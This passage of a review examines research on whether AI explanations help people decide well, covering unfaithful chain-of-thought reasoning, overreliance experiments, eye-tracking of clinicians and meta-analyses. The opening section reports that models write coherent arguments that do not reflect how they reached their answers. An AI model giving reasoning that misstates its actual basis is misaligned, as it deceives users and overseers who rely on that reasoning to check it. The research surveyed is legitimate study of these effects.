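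In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both questions and wrote a coherent argument each time. The contradiction rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are lower limits on unfaithful reasoning, because a model can also give consistent answers for reasons it never states. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both tests.

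An earlier study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), examined cases in which a model made a mistake in its written steps but still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model corrected the mistake in writing, but in other cases it left the mistake uncorrected, so the written steps can't have produced the right answer. Across three models and four datasets, right answers after uncorrected mistakes were less common under conditions that made written corrections more common.

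Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of faithfulness, and part of Sun's thesis examines how reliable the existing measures are. Written reasons may not show how the model reached its answer, so for now an analyst should treat them as an argument about the payment that she can check against the file.

### Puzzles and exam questions

An unfaithful explanation could still improve a decision if it contained a sound argument about the case. Few studies have tested this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that most work on written explanations has measured trust and reliance, not how good the resulting decisions were.

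Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with science and engineering students in *The Persuasion Paradox* (later retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*). In the first, 27 students solved visual pattern puzzles. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap, and could change their answer each time. The analysis covered 206 trials in which the student and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. Over the whole experiment, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanation.

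The second experiment had five groups of 20 students and an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students were 24.6% accurate alone, 53.5% with the AI's answer, 57.0% with its answer and a written explanation, and 60.5% with the AI's probabilities for all eight possible answers. Cohen and colleagues also measured how often students recovered from the AI's errors by rejecting its wrong answer and picking the right one. Students with written explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), and students with probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%).

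The first version of the paper presented this as a firm finding, with a p-value below .001 for the differences in recovery. But it reported the same test statistic, 50.55, for both recovery and accuracy. In the latest version, the p-value for recovery is .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. That test compares all the groups, not just written explanations and probabilities.

The groups also differed in the AI model and the puzzles they were given. The written-explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probability group saw answers from a network built for these puzzles. The researchers chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each group. If the errors in one set were easier to spot, recovery would differ even if the displays had no effect.

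Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, which used logical reasoning questions from the law-school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again answered six correctly.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Recovered from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
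| AI's answer and experts' explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's answer and its own explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the AI's own explanations, students were more accurate than the AI, which is rare in this research. They were better at both following right answers and correcting wrong ones. The test statistic given for recovery is again the same as the one for accuracy, so it isn't clear that the differences in recovery are significant. Still, the gain of 24 percentage points in accuracy over the AI's bare answer is large.

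Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit text problems better than visual puzzles, where readers have to translate the words back into shapes. The explanations may also have helped because ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about every answer choice, so students could read about the right answer even when the AI recommended another. The probabilities gave students less warning of the AI's mistakes, because the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer.

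### Plausible reasons for wrong diagnoses

Xu and colleagues showed 623 lay people 12 photographs each and asked them to judge whether each one was of a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI classifier got ten of the 12 right. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images or GPT-4V's written reasons.

When the classifier was right, seeing its answer alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and seeing written reasons as well raised it by 13.4. When the classifier was wrong, the answer alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and the answer with written reasons lowered it by 21.1, a statistically significant extra loss. Written reasons still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the classifier was usually right, but the differences in overall gain were not significant. If the same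 effects held at other levels of classifier accuracy, written reasons would do better than the answer alone whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time.

The wrong explanations mostly applied real criteria to ambiguous features and seldom described signs that were absent from the picture. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, for example, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes such explanations as intentionally low quality, but the researchers used the model's first output without selecting or refining it. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found vague or generic explanations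 more convincing.

The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in each photograph. Working alone, the physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this by about 26 percentage points, and seeing the answer with written reasons raised it by about 18, though the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians had resisted the AI's errors.

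The accuracy figures don't fully support that conclusion. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much, and a physician could have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another without affecting the result. Better evidence for the value of experience comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only in cases where the AI was right. This measure has a similar weakness, since it counts a person who didn't know the harder diagnoses as deferring to the AI. The physicians' resistance may also have depended on when they saw the AI's answer. The share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw the diagnosis and written reasons before making their own judgement.

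### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects that address social problems. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real submissions should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, and some also saw its written reasons. The researchers compared these decisions with those of a panel of four experts.

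One study's reported results changed between versions. A 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but adding written reasons removed the benefit. Wright calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, though more than two-thirds were community screeners.

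In the later version, the written reasons had the most effect when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Participants who read them rejected more submissions that the expert panel would have kept. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026) reports agreement with the AI of about 75% in both groups that saw its recommendations and 54% in the group that didn't. If those figures are right, the written reasons changed which recommendations people followed more than they increased overall agreement. The study judged decisions against the opinions of the four panel members, not against whether the projects succeeded.

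### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Written explanations seemed to help experts in a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, in their own words, from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

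The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a plain diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses added 2.5 points, but this was not significant. That result is disappointing for displays of alternatives, although the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was also correct less often than its single diagnoses.

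The prompts changed the advice as well as the explanation. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis would have gained five points from the better advice alone, so the reasoning may have contributed only a small part of the 7.2-point gap. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the gap was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (p = .081).

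Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same classifier's diagnoses with and without the text.

### Asking follow-up questions

Supporters of written explanations can answer that these experiments used fixed text. In a conversation, an analyst could ask what she wants to know, such as "Would the model still decline this payment if the addresses matched?" The answer will be right if the software changes the address and reruns the fraud model, but it may be wrong if the language model just writes a plausible reply.

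Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, built a system that explains alerts about cyberattacks on drones. A language model, Llama 3.1, identifies which kind of explanation the operator is asking for, calls the software that calculates it and summarises the result in prose. The system can report SHAP contributions, counterfactuals, the effect of changing an input, and how a given input generally affects the detector. A dashboard offered the same explanations as charts and controls.

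Fifty-seven people with some experience of AI each reviewed 20 alerts, recording a decision before and after using their display. The detector was right about 14 of the alerts. The researchers made its stated confidence an unreliable sign of whether it was right, so that participants had to consider the explanations. As before, RAIR is the share of cases in which people followed correct advice after a wrong first judgement, and RSR is the share in which they kept a correct first judgement despite wrong advice.

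| What participants saw | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's verdict only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Verdict and dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 74% |
| Verdict and conversation | 0.48 | 0.11 | 71% |

When the detector was wrong, people who could ask questions abandoned nearly nine in ten of their correct judgements. They still rated their explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 compared with 3.90). Accepting every one of the detector's verdicts would have given a score of 70%, and both groups ended up about that accurate.

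The conversational interface used the same calculated explanations as the dashboard, so basing its text on better sources did not prevent overreliance. But the study doesn't establish that conversation was worse than the dashboard. The researchers tested for differences across all three groups, not between those two. With 19 people in each group and widely spread scores, the gap between 0.29 and 0.11 could be due to chance. The study required participants to have experience with AI but not with drones.

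Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, who co-wrote *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 become more persuasive when a user challenges them. This is another reason questions can fail as a check, since an analyst who objects to a recommendation may get a better-written defence of it instead of the new evidence she needs.

Chatbots can make information easier to find. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial managers either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard, both connected to the same simulated factory data. The managers completed three tasks of increasing complexity. Chatbot users reported less mental effort and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate.

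The managers did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions. This finding comes from what they said they would rely on, so it can't show whether they would have accepted a wrong answer. Neither interface recommended a decision, so the experiment tested ways of finding information more than ways of explaining advice. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of practice.

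### Checking the evidence behind the text

The strongest argument for written explanations may be that they can cite evidence. An analyst who reads "The password changed an hour before the payment" can check that claim in the login record, whereas a bar labelled "account takeover risk" gives her nothing to look up. She still has to decide whether the change points to fraud, since customers change their passwords too.

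In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, each of the 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two source documents that they could open on the same screen. One group got no further explanation, one got written reasons for the verdict, and one got written reasons for the AI's uncertainty. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research.

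| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, so the written reasons did not clearly help people reject wrong verdicts or clearly make them accept more. Warren and colleagues argue that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing overreliance. Their argument fits the results, and some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the documents. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them.

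Written reasons also replaced some of the participants' own checking. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. An accurate summary saves time, but readers who don't check it against the documents won't notice its errors.

The researchers removed the publishers' names from the documents to avoid bias. Some participants looked for other signs of reliability and gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. Language models can generate figures as easily as any other text, so an analyst needs to see the record a figure came from.

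The documents were also unusually easy to reach. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues review, AI answers linked to outside sources, and people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In one of those experiments, answers with sources still reduced overreliance, perhaps because the sources' names helped people judge the answers without reading further.

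## Whether operators look at explanations at all

In the fact-checking experiment, nearly half of the people who were given written reasons left at least one source document unopened, although the documents were on the same screen. Operators can ignore an explanation just as easily. A fraud analyst who goes straight from the score of 60 to the "decline" button has AI-only support in practice, even if her screen also shows an explanation.

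Most experiments described so far compared people who were given an explanation with people who weren't. If both groups decide equally well, the explanation may have been unhelpful, or people may not have read it. A bank would fix the first problem by changing what the explanation contains and the second by changing where or when it appears, so it needs to know which problem it has.

### Ways of measuring attention

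| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Whether the person understood what she saw |
| Decision time | The seconds between the AI's answer and the final choice | What she did in those seconds |
| Panel openings | Clicks that open an explanation | Whether she read it, and any display that needs no click |
| Hidden instruction | Whether she acts on a sentence planted in the explanation | Partial reading, which may have been enough |
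| Willingness to ask | Whether she requests an explanation or pays for one | Whether she would use it |

Eye trackers count fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one spot. Reading a paragraph takes more fixations than looking at a small chart, so a high count may only mean that an explanation is long.

People can also look at a display and misread it, and gaze data alone would not reveal the mistake. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 nurses and shift planners an AI's forecasts of how many staff a hospital ward would need. A shaded band around each forecast showed its uncertainty, and a button opened a note on how to read the band. When asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of care demand, participants scored only 0.38 on average, where 1 means naming all the right days and no wrong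 ones.

### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

One argument for explanations is that they help people reject dangerous advice. If so, doctors might look at them more when the advice is dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. Their intensive-care experience ranged from two months to 14 years.

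Each doctor wore eye-tracking glasses and assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examined a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, then told a researcher playing a nurse what doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure to give over the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

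Four explanations appeared around the recommendation at the same time:

- a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the AI's reckoning
- the predicted effect of a change in dose on the patient's risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations per patient when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a statistically significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of this difference to the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a clear difference.

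The contrast is weaker than it appears from the raw numbers. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, and the researchers calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this kind. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that doctors turned to the explanations when the advice was dangerous, but doesn't rule it out.

The doctors also had little to gain from looking. For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't help a doctor spot an unsafe dose. The unsafe doses were also so extreme that a doctor could often have recognised the danger from the number alone. The pattern might have been different if the errors had been subtler and the explanations had made them easier to detect.

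The doctors' ratings of an explanation did not correlate with how often they had looked at it, for any of the four explanations. After the experiment, they rated the explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness but the influential past cases at only 1.4. Yet those cases drew about six times as much gaze as their share of the doctors' view would predict, compared with about three times for the list of important inputs.

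The mismatch arose partly because the past cases took up more text, and a doctor has to read a paragraph before deciding that it is useless. Attention therefore doesn't reliably measure usefulness. Ratings don't reliably measure attention either, so a hospital that only surveyed its doctors would learn that they valued the explanations, but not whether they had consulted them when it mattered.

### An instruction that 87% of people missed

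In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust and assumed participants would read the explanations. Their analysis covers 283 online participants, who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants saw grades, background and finances, made a first choice, saw the AI's answer and made a final choice. The AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly.

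One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each fact had influenced the AI's output, shown as coloured highlighting in the table of facts, a bar chart or text. Participants spent less than five seconds on this step in 44.8% of cases. The median time before the final choice was 5.9 seconds, although that figure includes the 72 people who saw no explanation.

In the second round of the study, which used the bar chart and the text, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the facts and the AI's advice. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

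The test shows that few people read every word of an explanation they had no reason to consult, but not that 87% ignored explanations in general. The instruction appeared with the easiest of the 15 students, and every participant's first choice was correct and matched the AI's, so nobody needed the explanation to decide. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. A few participants may also have read it and been reluctant to give an answer they knew was wrong.

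When the AI agreed with a participant's first choice, the final choice took 54% as long as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, the final choice took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times with the bar chart and 4.0 times with text, although all three carried the same kind of information. Participants probably spent much of that extra time just reading a paragraph or finding a bar. People who took longer over their first choice also took longer over their final one, perhaps because they were less sure. Experience with AI and knowledge of the subject made no clear difference.

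Participants who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, while those who took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. Hard cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that reading made people less accurate. But a bank could not identify its careless analysts by timing them.

The formats that held people's attention longest also did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Text and bar charts made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants who had used AI before did better with text, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, but the researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically.

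### Looking at the explanation or at the evidence

An analyst who spends longer on an explanation may spend less time on the payment itself. Rollwagen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in another part of their study, in which the same 16 nurses and planners reviewed an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. They saw six suggestions without explanations and six each with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

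The median share of gaze on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7% when the screen showed reasons, while the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted about as many of the six suggestions with reasons (4.50) as without them (4.44), and their confidence barely changed.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. People may also have checked less even though the need was just as great. They would have used the plan to find out whether a shift really had too many staff. The study didn't measure whether people accepted the right suggestions, so its results don't show which interpretation is correct.

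Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, designed their explanations to direct people back to the evidence. A verifiable explanation lets the operator check the answer against the case with less effort than solving the case unaided. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was right for 18 of them. Half the participants had a button that opened an evidence card, which told them where on the image to look and which signs to look for, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card contained no heatmap and no further diagnosis.

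| When the AI was wrong | No card available | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between the advice and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Seconds looking at the X-ray | 4.26 | 5.12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card also increased switching and viewing time when the AI was right, but by less than when it was wrong. This difference is harder to interpret because the same six X-rays always came with wrong advice, and they may have been more ambiguous than the others. The comparison in the table doesn't have this problem, because both groups saw the same images.

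The group with the card spent longer on the whole decision, but the share of that time spent on the X-ray did not change. More switching could also indicate confusion. So Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved diagnosis, and the difference in rejected advice is too small to support that claim. Still, participants with the card looked at the X-ray for longer, whereas the nurses' attention moved away from the shift plan.

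The wording probably explains some of this contrast, although the tasks also differed in many other ways. "Reduction of overstaffing" is a reason to accept a suggestion, but it doesn't show where to check it. A card that reads "look at the lower edge of the lung" is of little use unless the reader looks there. In the card payment example, "address mismatch" resembles the nurses' explanation, while "compare the delivery address with the one the customer gave in March" resembles the evidence card.

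### What people open when nobody makes them

Eye tracking is impractical in most offices, but software can count clicks. Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026, *CAIA in Practice*) gave 34 professional counsellors an AI assistant for four weeks of email counselling, with trained students playing the clients. Beside each email exchange, counsellors could open panels containing AI-written summaries, a diagram of the client's relationships, hypotheses about the client's situation and suggestions for the next step.

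The software logged 1,128 panel openings by the 31 counsellors who agreed to tracking. Suggestions for the next step accounted for 16.8% of openings and hypotheses for 15.8%. The annotations panel, an ordinary tool for highlighting passages in the client's emails, came last with 3.2%. It contained nothing written by the AI, so its low share isn't evidence that people ignore explanations.

The hypotheses panel was the second most opened, although seven of the ten comments on it were negative and some counsellors called the hypotheses superficial. Steigerwald and colleagues think the hypotheses were useful as something to argue with. The doctors' opinions had not matched their use of explanations either, since they rated explanations highly whether or not they looked at them much.

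The trial itself may also have prompted counsellors to open the panels. The researchers had asked them to explore the tools and comment on them, and the counsellors mostly opened the panels in the order they appeared on the screen. A panel was open during 53% of the sessions in which counsellors typed replies, but some of those panels may have stayed open from earlier. The summaries also linked to the passages they were based on, but a count of panel openings doesn't show whether anyone followed those links.

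In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) added explanations to a tutoring program that gave students hints while they learned an algorithm, and recorded the students' clicks and gaze. Of the 30 students who received hints, 24 clicked for an explanation at least once. Those 24 opened explanations for about three-quarters of their hints and looked at them for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, though individual averages ranged from under a second to 140 seconds. Students who enjoyed demanding thinking looked for longer.

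The six who never clicked had received only one to three hints each. They said the hints were clear enough or that they hadn't wanted hints. Those who clicked reported more trust in the hints than a group without explanations, but they did not learn significantly more.

Figures from systems in everyday use are hard to find. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes one that scheduled shifts for 156 nurses in the second half of 2023. By the third month, 148 of them had adopted it, but only 82, or 52.6% of all 156, regularly engaged with its SHAP explanations. Nurses who engaged more often were more satisfied with the system, though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to explore it.

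Most of the evidence on attention comes from laboratories and short trials, which can overstate or understate how much operators look at explanations. A doctor wearing eye-tracking glasses may look more than usual because she knows she is being watched, and a paid online participant may look less because he wants to finish quickly. These studies also miss how attention changes over months of use. An analyst who finds the explanations for her first hundred payments unhelpful may stop reading them, as fraud analysts in one study seemed to do.

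### Choosing not to know

People may also avoid an explanation because they suspect what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that the study had 2,512 participants. Each saw two unemployed borrowers. An AI rated one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

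Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that, when given the option, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of its rating before deciding on a loan. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid.

Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the prediction but less keen to see the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that they avoided the explanation 8.8 percentage points more often. The gap faded when Chan described the explanation as purely financial, and it almost vanished when the borrowers' race and gender were hidden. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan that Chan (2025) registered, replaces those details with whether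 the borrower's phone number was odd or even. If participants paid for repayment had simply thought that the prediction told them all they needed, they should have skipped explanations of every kind more often, and they didn't.

Learning from an explanation that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or gender made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to override it. So people with money at stake had a reason to choose what Chan calls willful ignorance. If they didn't look at the explanation, they could follow the profitable advice without knowing that it was discriminatory.

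The bonus can explain only part of the skipping, since more than half of the participants declined the explanation and the bonus changed that share by less than nine points. The participants were also playing a role for a dollar at most. Real loan officers have more money at stake, but they also have an employer and a regulator who may later ask what they knew. When other participants could cut the bonuses of people who had followed biased advice, they imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

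A separate experiment removed the question of fairness and found a different reason for skipping explanations. Participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan that the AI rated as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They stated how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

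That fact makes the explanation more valuable. If the explanation shows that the gap caused the high rating, the participant can tell that the AI misread it and discount the rating. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, as if knowing one fact about the borrower made the other unnecessary. When Chan walked participants through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

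The fraud analyst is in the same position when she knows that a customer has just moved house. She can tell whether the model's score is wrong only if she finds out that it depended on the old address, but she may feel that she needs the model's reasons less because she has information that the model lacks.

### Neglect or a sensible saving

Skipping an explanation may be careless, or it may be a reasonable way to save time when the answer already looks right. Suppose the analyst thinks a payment is fraudulent and the model agrees. Reading the explanation is worthwhile if

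chance that both are wrong × chance that the explanation reveals it × cost of the error > cost of reading

Suppose a fraud reviewer at a bank and the AI agree that a payment should be declined, and that they are both wrong in 5% of such cases. Declining a genuine payment costs the bank £100, and the 20 seconds she would spend reading the explanation cost it 20p. If the explanation would expose one in ten of these shared errors, reading it saves 50p on average, which is more than her time costs, so she should read it. If it would expose only one in 50, reading it saves 10p, which is less than her time costs, so she should move on to the next payment.

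Much of the evidence suggests that people who skip explanations have good reason to. The online participants who predicted whether students would drop out spent longer on the AI's answer when it contradicted their own, and their quick decisions were no worse than their slow ones. The students who never asked for reasons said they didn't need them. In earlier experiments, explanations seldom helped people reject wrong advice, so people had less to gain from reading them. Forcing analysts to open an explanation won't help unless it contains something that could change their minds.

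However, agreement with an AI is less reassuring than it feels. The accuracy and switching rates that Spillner and colleagues report imply that when a participant's first choice matched the AI's, both were wrong about a fifth of the time. Participants changed their minds in only 0.68% of such cases. If operators read explanations only when they disagree with the AI, the explanations can't help them catch errors they share with it.

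Chan's results also cast doubt on how well people judge what an explanation is worth, because his participants offered less for one just when it had become more useful to them. The calculation also depends on whether the analyst considers the customer, who may have a card refused at the till, or only the 20 seconds she spends herself.

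## Whether explanations make decisions more accurate

An experiment that compares people who have explanations with people who have AI support without them averages over operators who read explanations and operators who skip them, so it measures roughly what an organisation would gain by adding explanations to its screens. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 such studies from 27 articles (XAI stands for explainable AI). Participants in all of them classified cases, and each decision was either right or wrong.

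People's accuracy varies more on some tasks than on others, so a gain of two percentage points can be large in one study and trivial in another. Haag therefore expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy without) / standard deviation of individual accuracy

Suppose the bank's analysts decide 80% of payments correctly with the model's score alone and 82% with an explanation. If the standard deviation of their accuracy is 10 points, the standardised mean difference is 0.2, and the gain moves an average analyst past about 8% of her colleagues. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the standardised difference is 0.5, and the same gain moves her past about 19% of them.

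| AI with explanations compared with | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, AI with explanations would raise accuracy by about five points over no support, but by less than one point over AI support without explanations. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the AI's recommendation. An earlier analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's predictions. Haag had three times as many articles and could detect a small effect, but both analyses suggest that explanations add little in practice.

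Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist, which includes how researchers assigned people to groups and how many participants they left out of the analysis.

| Risk of bias | Added effect of explanations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

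The effect in the low-risk studies was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. Haag reports a p-value of 0.02 for the middle row, which is incompatible with an interval that includes zero, so at least one of them is wrong.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. The added effect was 0.11 for attributions (which include score decompositions and heatmaps), 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was significantly above zero. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately harmful or moderately helpful on average. The three types did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't give a bank grounds to choose bar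 charts over counterfactuals.

Most of the disagreement between studies came from a few unusual results. When Haag removed five of them, the average stayed about the same, but the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Explanations seem to add very little in most experiments and make a large difference, for better or worse, in a few. Haag's analysis covers only overall accuracy, which can stay the same while people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

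### Heatmaps in 68 studies

Müller, in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024; journal version 2025), reviewed 68 studies in which people used heatmaps. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without heatmaps, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% reported harm and 70.2% reported no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could report all three, for different conditions or measures. The results are therefore mixed, and the percentages don't measure how often heatmaps help.

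The results depended heavily on the task. Heatmaps often helped people judge the AI, for example to find out whether it relied on something irrelevant in the picture, but rarely helped them judge the image itself, which is the operator's job. When they did help with images, it was usually because the AI was right. Experts who classified medical scans or sonar images of mines generally did no better with heatmaps than without. In one medical study, heatmaps helped experts recognise a disease that was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

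In one study, people guessed ages from photographs of faces about equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps, which suggests that neither helped much. Clear, well-placed heatmaps could even do harm by making people agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

In one notable exception, one kind of heatmap helped experienced chess players choose moves, though two other kinds led them to choose worse moves by highlighting too few squares or too many. In another, heatmaps used as feedback during training helped people learn to tell very similar categories apart. Müller suggests that heatmaps are useful when people don't know where to look, and less useful when they can see the relevant area but don't know how to interpret it, as with the wrinkles on a face.

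There is little evidence on professionals. Only 8.8% of the 68 studies tested experts in the subject of the images, and barely half reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Three larger trials since 2021 add to this evidence.

### A biased model in the hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, found that 76 of the 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive outcomes. Displays of explanations and uncertainty appeared in 53 studies and had both good and bad effects. It is harder to determine whether an explanation helps clinicians avoid mistakes when the AI is badly wrong.

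A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested whether explanations make clinicians' decisions more accurate, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant assessed two cases alone and six with an AI's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw the AI's explanations, which were heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

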